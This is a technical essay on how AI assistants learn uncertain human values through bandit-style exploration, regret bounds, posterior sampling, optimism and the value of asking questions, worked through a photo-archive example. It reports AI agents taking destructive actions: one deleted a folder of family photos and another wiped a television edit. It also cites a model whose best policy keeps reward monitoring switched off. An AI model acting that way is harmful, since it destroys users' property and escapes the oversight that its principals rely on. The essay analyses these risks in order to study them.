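# The cost of exploring over uncertain human values when actions have real consequences

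## Learning what a person wants while acting for them

Value learning is an approach to AI alignment in which a system starts out unsure what the person it serves wants and tries to find out. It can try an action and watch the reaction, ask a question, let someone else choose and observe the choice, or wait for more evidence. Trying an action is often the quickest, and it also completes the task if the system guessed correctly. But if the guess was wrong, the person gets a bad result, which can be permanent.

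*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda on getting agents to follow their users' intentions, credits the first formal treatment of the alignment problem to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. According to the wiki entry *Value Learning* on LessWrong, an online forum for alignment research, Dewey proposed replacing the agent's single fixed goal with a pool of utility functions (rules that score outcomes). The agent would assign each function a probability based on everything it had seen and done so far. It would then choose an action by averaging the scores across the pool, weighted by those probabilities.

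Each member of such a pool is a value hypothesis, a candidate account of what the person wants, written as a reward for each action or outcome. The system's posterior is the set of probabilities it assigns to its hypotheses given the evidence so far. Suppose an assistant is tidying a family photo archive full of near-duplicates. On one hypothesis the owner regards the duplicates as clutter, and on the other as keepsakes. The assistant starts with probabilities of 0.9 for clutter and 0.1 for keepsakes. It then finds that the owner once went through a folder by hand and left every duplicate in place. Say an owner would do this with probability 0.2 under the clutter hypothesis and 0.8 under the keepsakes hypothesis. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of this behavior under that hypothesis, which gives 0.18 and 0.08. It then rescales the two to sum to one, so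 the probability of clutter drops to about 0.69.

Two hypotheses are enough to show how the reasoning works, but realistic sets are far larger. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without telling it which house they had in mind. There were more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas most earlier experiments of this kind had around ten possible goals or fewer.

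### Bandits, exploration and regret

The standard mathematical model of learning by acting is the multi-armed bandit. The name comes from slot machines, called "one-armed bandits" in American slang. A gambler faces a row of them, does not know how well each one pays, and has to pick one per round. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) note in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* that Thompson's original motivation, in 1933, was clinical trials, where a doctor has to decide which of several treatments to give the next patient.

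Exploitation means playing the slot machine with the best record so far. Exploration means choosing an action partly for what it will teach. The two compete because the learner's own choices determine which rewards it sees. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) builds its treatment of the problem on this point. A gambler who always exploits may never return to the best machine if the first try on it was unlucky.

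Regret measures the damage: the total value lost compared with always taking the best action. If μ* is the average payoff of the best machine, Δᵢ is the amount by which machine i falls short of it, and Tᵢ(n) is the number of times the gambler has played machine i in n rounds, then

expected regret after n rounds = Σᵢ Δᵢ × E[Tᵢ(n)].

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call this version pseudo-regret, because it compares averages and ignores the luck of particular draws. Playing a machine 50 times when it pays 0.3 less than the best one adds 15 to the regret. Any learner has to play some inferior machines to discover that they are inferior, so zero regret is impossible. The usual aim is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per round falls to zero. For example, regret that grows as the square root of the number of rounds might be 10 after 100 rounds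 and 100 after 10,000, which reduces the average loss from 0.1 to 0.01. Several simple rules achieve roughly this rate in ordinary bandits, including posterior sampling (draw one hypothesis at random from the posterior and act as if it were true) and optimism (take the action that would be worth most if the uncertainty resolved favourably).

In *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) argue that an agent has to keep learning what people want while it acts, though less often as the answers come in. They point out that companies more or less separate the two when aligning language models, gathering human feedback in a training phase and then deploying the result. In their toy model, such an "explore then exploit" agent has regret that grows at least in proportion to time. However long the first phase lasts, it may miss the best action, and the agent then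 repeats that mistake every round. A developer could retrain the agent, but Jeon and Van Roy reply that periodic rounds of questioning also produce linear regret, because the questions themselves add to it.

### An unseen reward and somebody else's loss

The textbook bandit problem assumes that the agent can observe its payoff. That assumption often fails for a system that acts on a person's behalf, because nothing displays how satisfied the person is. Jeon and Van Roy model this situation as what they call a bandit alignment problem. The agent earns a reward each round but never observes it. It observes only the outcomes of its actions and the human's replies to its queries, and each query costs 1.

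In related work, the agent can influence what it observes. In one example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent walks through a row of cells and can press a button that switches monitoring on. It then observes its rewards but incurs a penalty. It still earns rewards when monitoring is off, but can't observe them. Once the agent knows where the good cell is, the best policy is to go there with monitoring off. In sparse-reward problems, by contrast, informative feedback is rare but the agent always observes the reward it receives. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) addresses the harder case in which some rewards remain unobservable whatever the agent does.

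The system can often observe the person's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this as a game between a human who knows the reward function and a robot that does not. Both receive the human's actual reward, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. They proved that the two can play optimally even if the robot's choices depend only on the current state of the world and its posterior. Such games are now usually called assistance games. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, define regret for these games by comparing the total reward that human and assistant obtain over T rounds with what the best joint policy, chosen in hindsight, would have obtained. In their version, the human observes a hidden state of the world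 and the assistant observes only the human's actions. Their algorithms achieve regret that grows roughly as T^(3/4), which is sublinear, but this regret is measured against only 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best joint policy's reward. They also proved that beating that fraction is computationally intractable.

All of this work assumes that the person knows what they want. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) drop that assumption in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, where the robot helps a person who is still finding out by trial and error. They criticize most earlier work for treating every choice as a more or less accurate expression of a settled preference.

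The other difference from the casino is who bears the losses. A gambler risks their own money, but an assistant that explores risks somebody else's photographs, savings or time. The regret formula has no term for whose loss it is or whether that person agreed to the experiment. Thompson's clinical trials already had this feature, since the doctor learns from giving a patient the inferior treatment and the patient bears the harm. In an assistance game, the robot's reward is the human's reward by definition, so a robot that maximises its reward does count the human's losses. But it estimates those losses from its posterior, and if the posterior is wrong, a harmful experiment can appear worthwhile.

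### Mistakes about values, mistakes about effects

An assistant can misjudge what a person wants, or it can misjudge what its own action will do. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of each, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot should throw out a stray candy wrapper but put aside a stray phone, which requires knowing something about what people want to keep. It should also not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet, and since nobody's preferences are in doubt there, it only has to know what water does to a live socket.

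Jeon and Van Roy give the two unknowns separate symbols, θ for the human's preferences and φ for the workings of the environment. In their simplest model each action has two possible outcomes, 1 and 0. The chance of a 1 is φ, and θ, which also lies between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the human favours a 1 from that action. The expected reward is

φθ + (1 − φ)(1 − θ).

Take an action that produces a 1 nine times in ten. If θ is 0.9, the action is worth 0.82 a round; if θ is 0.1, it is worth 0.18. The agent could repeat the action a million times, know φ to several decimal places, and still have no idea which of the two it is earning, because outcomes in this model carry no information about θ. Only a query does. (Jeon and Van Roy criticise the 2016 game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for the opposite simplification: there, both players know from the start how the environment works.)

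A widely reported accident shows why the distinction matters. In February 2026 Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop, and it deleted a folder with 15 years of her photographs, as Landymore reported in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*. In a message afterwards, the agent attributed the loss to a delete command it had run on a folder it took to be separate and empty. The evidence is Davidov's account and a screenshot, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* lists the case as an allegation. If the account is right, the agent was mistaken about the effects of its command. Asking whether she valued the pictures would not have prevented the loss, though asking for permission to run the command might have. The loss also fell on his wife, who had not given the instruction.

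The deletion had bypassed the Trash and standard recovery tools failed, but Apple's support staff told Davidov about an iCloud feature that restored the photographs, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*. The harm was therefore recoverable. Irreversible harm is a loss that no later action can repair, and a trap is a state from which there is no recovery. Which kind of harm an action causes may depend on something outside the action, here a backup that Davidov did not know he could use. Harm can also be more or less recoverable. Tom's Hardware reported in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* that an unsupervised agent with access to a production server wiped the finished edit of a television season. Editors can redo such an edit with months of work, but nobody can retake photographs of a child's third birthday.

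Irreversible actions seem to be a small part of what agents do at present. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message. Of these, 0.8% appeared irreversible, which is still about 8,000 actions. The figure is uncertain because Claude judged each call in isolation and Anthropic could not see safeguards that its customers had put in place elsewhere. Claude may have counted some actions that a backup could reverse and missed others that only looked harmless.

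Ordinary bandit theory mostly leaves out the harm that exploring can do. In the standard random version, every payoff lies between 0 and 1 and comes from a fixed distribution, so the worst possible play loses at most 1 and leaves the machines unchanged. A learner can therefore safely try everything. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues made safe exploration one of their five research problems. They defined the problem as ensuring that an agent's exploratory actions do not lead to negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. They observed that an Atari game limits how bad the consequences can get, while the real world often does not.

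### The photo archive in numbers

The assistant with the photo archive is a worked example. Commercial products already do similar work. Lacsina's *Too many photos on your phone?* describes Google's Gemini Spark, which picks out a user's best shots, edits them, builds albums and repeats such tasks automatically.

Assume that the assistant knows exactly what its actions do, so it is uncertain only about what the owner wants. It can permanently delete the near-duplicates, hide them in a folder from which the owner can restore them, or do nothing. It can also ask the owner first. The interruption counts as a loss of 1, but the answer reveals what the owner wants, and the assistant then takes the best action. The units are arbitrary, and only their proportions matter.

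| Choice | Owner sees clutter (probability 0.9) | Owner sees keepsakes (probability 0.1) | Expected value, one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −200 | −11 |
| Hide reversibly | 7 | −2 | 6.1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then act | 9 | −1 | 8 |

The last column weights each payoff by the probability of its hypothesis:

- Delete: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−200) = 9 − 20 = −11
- Hide: 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (−2) = 6.3 − 0.2 = 6.1
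- Do nothing: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0
- Ask, then act: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 1 = 8

In the last line, the assistant deletes the photos if the answer is "clutter" and leaves them alone if it is "keepsakes", because leaving them alone has a value of 0 and hiding them has a value of −2.

Deleting is the right action nine times in ten, but it has the worst expected value of the four actions. An assistant that acted only on its most probable hypothesis would delete. Deleting beats doing nothing only if the probability of clutter exceeds 200/210, about 0.952, and beats hiding only if it exceeds 198/201, about 0.985. Hiding is not the best action under either hypothesis, but it has the highest expected value when the assistant cannot ask.

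Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a small example with the same structure. A robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, and it will learn nothing more about how much the person values either item. If the person cares only about paperclips, making 90 paperclips is best, and likewise for staples. If the two matter equally on the robot's average estimate, making 90 of either is worth 45 and making 50 of each is worth 50. A robot that will learn nothing more should maximise the average reward over its posterior, which is the calculation in the table.

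With the same figures, an assistant that knew what the owner wanted would delete in one case and do nothing in the other, for an average of 9. Measured against that average, the expected regret in one round is 20 for deleting, 2.9 for hiding, 9 for doing nothing and 1 for asking. Doing nothing never harms the owner here, but it forgoes the 9 that the informed assistant would gain on average.

The choice comes up again with each new batch of photos, so it matters what the assistant learns from the first one. Deleting the photos and reversibly hiding them both reveal whether they are keepsakes, because the owner notices and reacts either way. If they are keepsakes, however, deleting them causes a loss of 200, while hiding them causes a loss of only 2. Doing nothing reveals nothing, so the posterior stays at 0.9 and 0.1. The example makes learning easier than it would be in practice, since a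 real owner might not miss a deleted picture for years, or might discover that it was a keepsake only by missing it.

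## How posterior sampling and optimism choose actions

The assistant can decide what to do with a single batch of photos by averaging over hypotheses, but this ignores what it could learn from the owner's reaction and use on the next batch. In principle, it could plan the whole sequence in advance and account for the value of every future observation, but this takes too much computation except in simple problems. Posterior sampling and optimism are two standard shortcuts.

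### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, repeats four steps:

1. Draw one hypothesis at random from the posterior, so that a hypothesis with probability 0.3 comes up three times in ten.
2. Work out which action would be best if that hypothesis were true.
3. Take that action.
4. Observe the result and update the posterior by Bayes' rule.

The chance of taking an action a is therefore the total probability of the hypotheses under which a is best:

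P(take a) = Σₕ P(h | evidence) × 1[a is best under h],

where the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same rule as an integral, for hypotheses that vary continuously.

In 1933, Thompson considered clinical trials in which each of two treatments goes to a share of patients equal to the probability that it is the better one. As evidence builds up for one treatment, more patients receive it. The idea attracted little attention until around 2010, when several studies found that it performed remarkably well in practice (Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, 2025, *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*).

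*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a gambler who has played machine A a thousand times and won 600 times, machine B a thousand times and won 400 times, and machine C five times and won twice. Posterior sampling now plays A with probability 0.82, C with probability 0.18 and B almost never. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best record would stay with A and learn nothing more about C. One who sometimes picks a machine at random would try B as often as C, even though B is almost certainly worse than A.

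In tasks with several steps, the agent has to keep each hypothesis it draws for a while. Russo and colleagues illustrate this with a long corridor that has a reward at one end, but the agent doesn't know which end. An agent that draws a new hypothesis at every step wanders back and forth, and the time it needs to reach either end grows exponentially with the corridor's length. If it draws once and keeps walking in the same direction, it learns where the reward is in a single trip. An assistant built this way might sort a whole archive based on one random draw.

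### Optimism

An optimistic agent estimates the highest value each action could plausibly have given the evidence, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Unlike posterior sampling, this requires no random draw. If the estimate is right, the agent collects a high reward. Otherwise, the lower reward brings the estimate down, and the agent eventually switches to another action.

The best-known version for bandits is the upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB. Brunskill (2026) gives its formula in *Lecture 10* of a Stanford course on reinforcement learning:

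UCB(a) = Q̂(a) + √(2 log(1/δ) / N(a)).

Here Q̂(a) is the average payoff of action a so far, N(a) is the number of times the agent has tried it, and δ is a small probability that sets how cautious the bound is. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks as the agent tries the action more often.

If the gambler with the three machines plans to play n = 10,000 rounds and sets δ to 1/n², the value in Brunskill's theorem, the bounds are 0.79 for A, 0.59 for B and 3.11 for C. C's bound is far above 1, the most any machine can pay, because C has been played only five times. UCB plays C next. If C keeps paying out two times in five, UCB stays with it until C has been played about 240 times, then returns to A.

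The shrinking bonus also explains why regret grows slowly. With high probability, the best machine's bound never falls below its true average payoff. The agent therefore plays an inferior machine only while that machine's bound is higher still. Once the bonus has shrunk to half the machine's shortfall Δ, this is very unlikely, and it takes 16 log n / Δ² plays to get there. Each of those plays costs Δ. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the theorem in Brunskill's lecture is

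expected regret after n rounds ≤ Σᵢ (3Δᵢ + 16 log n / Δᵢ),

where the sum runs over the inferior machines. With two machines and a shortfall of 0.3, the bound is about 492 after 10,000 rounds and 738 after a million. Choosing at random would lose 1,500 and 150,000.

Posterior sampling works for a similar reason. It keeps trying every action that might be best and drops those the evidence rules out. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) makes the link precise by converting regret bounds for UCB into bounds for posterior sampling. Qu and colleagues derive a bound that grows as the square root of the number of rounds. Both results are Bayesian, so they average regret over the hypotheses, weighted by prior probability. A loss that occurs only under a hypothesis with prior probability 0.1 therefore counts for a tenth of its size.

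The two methods can perform very differently. Russo and colleagues simulated a service that recommends 100 out of 1,000 items and learns from clicks. Over 20,000 rounds, posterior sampling had a cumulative regret of 72, while UCB with its standard bonus had 1,223. Even a rule that never explored on purpose had only 135. UCB did badly because it was too optimistic, treating all 100 recommended items as if each were as attractive as the evidence allowed. Cutting the bonus to a twentieth reduced its regret to 115. In a smaller version with 50 items, a tuned UCB did better than posterior sampling, with a regret of 160 compared with 183.

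### What the guarantees need

The most basic requirement is feedback. UCB needs to observe payoffs to compute their average. Posterior sampling can use other evidence, but Bayes' rule changes the posterior only if that evidence is more likely under some hypotheses than others.

Losses also have to be bounded. Brunskill's theorem assumes payoffs between 0 and 1, and Qu and colleagues assume that extreme payoffs are about as rare as in a bell curve. Any finite range of payoffs can be rescaled to fit between 0 and 1, but the regret bound then grows in proportion to the range. Payoffs in the photo example run from −200 to 10, so a regret of 1 after rescaling is a loss of 210 on the original scale.

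Mistakes must be recoverable too. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) formalize this condition in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, which covers almost any environment. They consider an agent that follows the worst possible policy for a time and then switches to the best one. The environment is recoverable if the value lost to the bad start shrinks to zero as time goes on. Under this condition and mild assumptions about how the agent discounts future rewards, they prove that posterior sampling has sublinear regret. Without recoverability, regret can grow in proportion to time, because one early mistake may leave the agent in a trap.

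Finally, the truth has to be among the hypotheses, since no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. An owner might regard most near-duplicates as clutter but treasure those of a parent who has died. An assistant whose only hypotheses are clutter and keepsakes can never learn this. Unrealistic starting probabilities matter less, though in simulations by Russo and colleagues they made posterior sampling learn more slowly and increased its regret.

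These guarantees also concern the long run. Russo and colleagues describe a gambler who is waiting for friends and may have time for fewer plays than there are machines. The gambler would do better to settle for a decent machine than to keep looking for the best one. Many decisions an assistant makes for one person, such as which old letters to throw away, come up only once or a few times.

### The photo archive, batch after batch

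The photo example can meet all of these conditions. Suppose the owner feels the same way about every batch, and the assistant can only delete a batch, hide it or do nothing. Deleting is best if the duplicates are clutter, and doing nothing is best if they are keepsakes. Posterior sampling therefore deletes the first batch with probability 0.9 and does nothing with probability 0.1. Its expected value in that round is 0.9 × (−11) + 0.1 × 0 = −9.9.

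After an idle round, the assistant faces the same odds again. If the photos are keepsakes, the probability that it has deleted a batch is 0.9 after one round, 0.99 after two and 0.999 after three, so it is certain to delete one eventually. The posterior moves to keepsakes only after the owner reacts to a deletion, and from then on the assistant leaves the photos alone.

The expected regret over a long run has two parts:

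- If the photos are clutter, the assistant idles for 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, rounds on average before it first deletes. Each idle round forgoes 10. Weighted by the probability of clutter, this adds 0.9 × 1.11 = 1.
- If they are keepsakes, it deletes one batch and loses 200. Weighted by 0.1, this adds 20.

The total stays at 21 no matter how many batches follow. An assistant that knew the owner's wishes would gain 9 per round on average, or 450 over 50 rounds. Posterior sampling does very well by the usual standard, because it loses less than 5% of that gain and its average regret per round tends to zero.

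Under optimism, the assistant chooses the action with the highest possible value. Deleting could be worth up to 10, compared with 7 for hiding and 0 for doing nothing, so the assistant immediately deletes the first batch. Its expected regret is 0.1 × 200 = 20, slightly lower than with posterior sampling because it never chooses to do nothing.

Suppose the loss from deleting a keepsake is 20 instead of 200, perhaps because the owner has printed copies. Posterior sampling draws from the same probabilities and acts the same way, because its choice depends only on which action is best under each hypothesis, not on how large the loss from a wrong guess would be. Its expected regret, however, is now 3. An assistant that averaged over its hypotheses in a single round would change its behaviour, because deleting is worth −11 with the larger loss and 7 with the smaller one.

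| Rule | Batch lost if keepsakes? | Long-run regret, loss of 200 | Long-run regret, loss of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior sampling | Yes, eventually | 21 | 3 |
| Optimism | Yes, at once | 20 | 2 |
| Hide the first batch, then follow the reaction | No | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Ask once, then act | No | 1 | 1 |

Low regret is compatible with near-certain harm to a minority. Suppose that ninety of a hundred owners see their old photographs as clutter and ten see them as keepsakes. Under posterior sampling or optimism, all ten lose a batch of photographs, but the average regret is low because the other ninety do so well. Measuring regret separately for each owner does not reveal the problem either. An owner with keepsakes suffers a regret of 200 once and none afterwards, which averages 4 per round over 50 rounds and 0.2 over 1,000. This owner's regret is sublinear even though the photographs are never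 recovered.

Neither rule ever chooses hiding, although it would have revealed the owner's wishes at a fraction of the loss. Posterior sampling takes only actions that are best under some hypothesis, and hiding is second best under the clutter hypothesis and worse than doing nothing under the keepsakes hypothesis. Optimism has the same limitation here because the action with the highest possible payoff is also the best action under the hypothesis that gives that payoff. In Jeon and Van Roy's model, this limitation also keeps posterior sampling from ever asking questions.

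Russo and colleagues and Leike and colleagues both describe this weakness in posterior sampling. In Russo and colleagues' tutorial, one special action reveals which of the others is best but never pays the maximum itself, so posterior sampling ignores it and tries the others one by one. Leike and colleagues describe a row of machines in which one always pays slightly less than 1, one unknown machine pays exactly 1, and the rest pay nothing. Suppose the reliable machine pays 0.99 and the agent has 100 rounds and 100 machines to search. Sticking with the reliable machine earns 1 less in total than playing the perfect machine every round. Posterior sampling searches for the perfect machine and earns about 50 less.

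Russo and colleagues suggest letting the agent choose only among actions whose expected reward reaches some minimum. With a minimum of 0, the photo assistant may not delete until the probability of clutter exceeds 0.952. Until then, hiding is the best permitted action under the clutter hypothesis, so posterior sampling hides the first batch with probability 0.9 and learns from the reaction. Its long-run regret falls from 21 to 3.9, and no owner loses a keepsake. But this precaution still relies on the posterior, so an assistant that wrongly started with a 0.99 probability of clutter could delete straight away.

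### Garrabrant's defence of posterior sampling

The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant defends posterior sampling on different grounds in *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*, a post he describes as mostly propaganda for it. He compares three ways for an agent to choose an action when it is uncertain which hypothesis is true. Under averaging, the agent takes the action with the highest average reward, weighting each hypothesis by its probability. Under voting, each action's share of the vote is the total probability of the hypotheses under which it is best, and the agent takes the action with the largest share. Under posterior sampling, the agent chooses each action with a probability equal to its share. If the photo assistant could not ask, it would hide the first batch under averaging, delete it under voting, and delete it nine times in ten under posterior sampling.

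He also argues that posterior sampling helps the agent learn. Suppose a hypothesis is right about everything except that it predicts wolves will eat the agent if it takes a certain action. An agent that averages over its hypotheses may never take that action, even if it is the best one, and so never discover that there are no wolves. Random experiments at a fixed rate would reveal the truth, but the agent would go on taking worse actions at random forever. If the rate falls over time, the hypothesis might predict wolves only on days that are powers of two, and the experiments might miss all of those days. Posterior sampling avoids both problems. Each time the agent takes a wrong action, the hypotheses that favoured it lose probability, on average, relative to the true one. The probability that the agent takes the right action approaches 1, and the share of its time spent exploring falls to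 zero.

The fairness argument rests on a piece of mathematics. Garrabrant's formula picks the action probabilities that maximise a geometric average, taken over the hypotheses, of the chance that the agent does what each hypothesis recommends. If p is the probability of deleting, the photo assistant maximises

p^0.9 × (1 − p)^0.1,

which peaks at p = 0.9, exactly the choice of posterior sampling. An ordinary average, 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), is highest at p = 1 and gives the keepsakes hypothesis no influence at all. The geometric average falls to zero if any hypothesis has no chance of determining the action, so every hypothesis gets a share in proportion to its probability. Garrabrant likens this to proportional representation. He also sees an advantage in counting votes instead of rewards, because an improbable hypothesis cannot take over the agent's decisions by promising enormous stakes.

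He explicitly assumes that the agent knows what it is trying to optimise, gets good feedback on how well it is doing, and has a bounded reward. The agent also maximises only the current day's reward. This choice assumes that good feedback arrives without waiting for the distant future, which he calls a substantial philosophical assumption. His hypotheses differ about how the world will respond to an action, whereas value hypotheses differ about whether the response is good.

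The learning argument still holds after this change only if the person's reactions reveal what they want, as they do in the photo example. But if the owner never looked at the archive, no deletion would provide evidence against the clutter hypothesis. Posterior sampling would then delete nine batches in ten indefinitely, at an expected regret of 18.9 per round, or 945 over 50 rounds.

The fairness argument seems even weaker. Proportional representation makes sense among people because each has a claim to be heard, but the hypotheses here are rival descriptions of one owner, and only one is true. Ignoring a false description is unfair to nobody. A share of the decisions also gives little protection when a single bad decision can cause the loss. The keepsakes hypothesis determines one action in ten, and any of the other nine can destroy the photographs. The property that keeps far-fetched stakes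 from dominating also prevents a realistic loss of 200 from counting for more than a loss of 20.

One reader objected to the argument in a comment on the post, using the example of a suitcase with a six-digit lock. Each turn, you can guess the combination or pass. A right guess earns 10, a wrong guess 1, and passing 9. Posterior sampling never passes, because under each hypothesis a particular combination is correct and entering it is the best action. Its expected reward in the first round is therefore about 1, when passing would have earned 9 for certain. The reader pointed out that if all the combinations are instead treated as chance outcomes within a single hypothesis, the agent averages over them and passes.

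Garrabrant's framework allows this, because it takes the ordinary average of rewards within each hypothesis and the geometric average only between hypotheses. Treating clutter and keepsakes as two possibilities within one hypothesis would likewise make the photo assistant hide the batch. But he has no general rule for which possibilities to group into one hypothesis, and says it depends on context. In his reply to the reader, he relied instead on posterior sampling's long-run guarantees. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a December 2025 follow-up by another writer, rederives posterior sampling from the same ideas and reports many open questions.

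### Optimism in preference training

Developers of language models already use exploration to learn what people want, in a setting where a bad guess does little harm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model writes two responses to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) describes three steps in each round. The developer first fits a reward model, which predicts raters' choices, to the comparisons collected so far. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version of itself. Finally, the updated model writes new pairs of responses for the raters.

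Ordinarily, the only exploration comes from randomness in the model's writing. If the model rarely produces the kind of response people would like best, raters may never see one. Optimistic methods add a bonus to the predicted reward of unfamiliar responses, so the model produces more of them for raters to judge. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes such a bonus as the common core of recent methods. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) pairs a response from the current model with one from its predecessor, and its bonus depends on how uncertain the estimated reward is.

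Designing the bonus has proved difficult. Li and colleagues showed that, under the usual penalty, training with an established formulation of the bonus produces the same models as training without it. Under some other penalties, it even pushes the model towards responses that the reference model already writes often. This happens because the formulation raises rewards for the responses a well-rewarded model would write, and the penalty keeps that model near the reference. Several practical methods still worked because their implementations departed from the theory.

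Li and colleagues' own bonus is larger for responses that the reference model rarely writes. Under the usual penalty, their best variant raised the win rate against the starting model from 78.4% to 81.0% for one language model and from 73.1% to 75.0% for another. The benefit was greater after training on mathematics problems that the reference model had failed to solve in two attempts. In that case, the average share of test problems solved within 16 attempts across three benchmarks rose from 56.9% to as much as 62.8%.

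Other ways of using uncertainty can save many more judgements. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) had a model write 16 responses to each prompt and requested a judgement on the pair whose comparison was most uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 judgements, their method matched conventional training on 200,000, although part of the gain came from updating the model continuously.

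Preference training suits exploration because a rater reads the responses and nobody acts on them. If the model tries out a terrible piece of advice, the rater loses a minute, and the resulting judgement makes similar advice less likely. Feedback arrives at once, losses are small and about equal, and mistakes are easy to undo. These experiments used automated raters instead of people. Asghari and colleagues used a reward model, as did Li and colleagues in their main tests, with an automatic answer checker for the mathematics problems. Asghari and colleagues suggest extending their method to AI agents, whose exploratory outputs could include a command to delete a folder.

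## Weighing the cost of a question against the value of its answer

The assistant could ask the owner before deleting a batch of photos. An assistant using posterior sampling or optimism never asks in the photo example, even though asking has the lowest long-run regret of the options considered so far. But an assistant that asks about every trivial decision saves its owner no work, so the assistant needs a way to tell which questions are worth the interruption.

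### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do by choosing after it hears an answer instead of choosing now. If y stands for a possible answer and a for an action, then

value of information = Σᵧ P(y) × maxₐ E[value of a | y] − maxₐ E[value of a].

In the photo example, the first term is 9 and the second, the value of hiding, is 6.1. The answer is therefore worth 2.9 before subtracting 1 for the interruption, so asking leaves the owner 1.9 better off than hiding.

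In general, the assistant should ask a question when the value of the answer exceeds the cost of asking. An answer has no value if it could not change what the assistant does, even if it would reveal a lot about the owner.

The same reasoning shows when the assistant may delete without asking. Let p be the probability that the photos are keepsakes. Asking incurs a certain loss of 1, while deleting without asking incurs a loss of 200 with probability p. Deleting without asking is better only if 200p is less than 1, so p must be below 0.5%. The acceptable chance of error is the loss from asking divided by the loss from the error. If a wrong deletion lost 20, the limit would be 5%. The limit is much looser for leaving the photos alone, because wrongly keeping clutter forgoes only 10. Once p exceeds 90%, the assistant does better to leave a single batch alone than to ask about it.

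The value of an answer depends heavily on the circumstances:

| Version of the photo example | Value of one answer |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 2.9 |
| The assistant cannot hide photos | 9 |
| The owner answers wrongly 5% of the time | 1.6 |
| The owner answers wrongly 10% of the time | 0.45 |
| The answer covers 50 batches, and the owner never notices hidden photos | 145 |

A reversible option such as hiding makes questions less valuable, because the assistant already has a decent choice without asking. Careless answers also make questions less valuable. If the owner clicks the wrong button one time in ten, a question that costs 1 is no longer worth asking, and the assistant should hide the photos instead. With a 5% error rate it should still ask, but in one batch out of 200 it will delete keepsakes because the owner clicked the wrong button.

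The last row shows why an assistant should not value an answer by the current decision alone. Hiding 50 batches without learning anything is worth 305, and acting on the owner's wishes is worth 450. A question that cost 5 would not be worth asking for one batch, but it would be well worth asking for 50. This calculation is easy when a single answer settles everything, but very hard when the assistant can ask many questions, each answer is noisy, and every answer affects which question to ask next.

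### A bandit with questions

Jeon and Van Roy looked for a simpler rule that would still lead the agent to ask the right questions. In their bandit alignment problem, each environment action has its own query, which costs 1. The human answers yes with probability θ, the degree to which they favour an outcome of 1 from that action. As before, φ is the probability that the action produces a 1, and the agent never observes its reward. At the start, the agent considers all values of φ and θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

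The agent learns little from a single reply. If θ is 0.7, the human replies yes seven times in ten, so the agent needs many replies to estimate θ well, and no finite number of them is enough to determine it exactly.

Posterior sampling never makes a query here because it takes only actions that are best under some hypothesis, which is also why it never hides photos. Under any hypothesis, each environment action has an expected reward of at least 0, while a query always has a reward of −1. Optimism never makes a query either. Jeon and Van Roy call such algorithms "information-blind".

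Without queries, the agent learns how the environment works but never learns which outcomes the human prefers, so it expects a value of 0.5 from every environment action. The best of 16 actions is typically worth about 0.8, so the agent loses about 0.3 per round forever.

An agent that explores first and exploits afterwards does ask questions, but its regret is still linear. During the first phase, it always picks the action or query it has tried least, so it keeps investigating actions that already look hopeless. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it then settles on the wrong action, one worth 0.02 less than the best. The expected loss is 0.001 a round, or 1 after a thousand rounds and 1,000 after a million. A developer who knew in advance how long the agent would run could lengthen the first phase to match. Jeon and Van Roy's theorem doesn't cover this case because it keeps the length of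 that phase fixed while the number of rounds grows.

Since asking at regular intervals forever also produces linear regret, the agent needs a rule that makes it ask less and less often.

### Information-directed sampling

The rule Jeon and Van Roy recommend is information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2014. Each round, the agent works out two quantities for every action and query. The first is the expected regret, Δ. The second is the information gained, I, which is the amount by which it expects the result to reduce its uncertainty about φ and θ. It then chooses the option, or a random mixture of two options, with the lowest ratio

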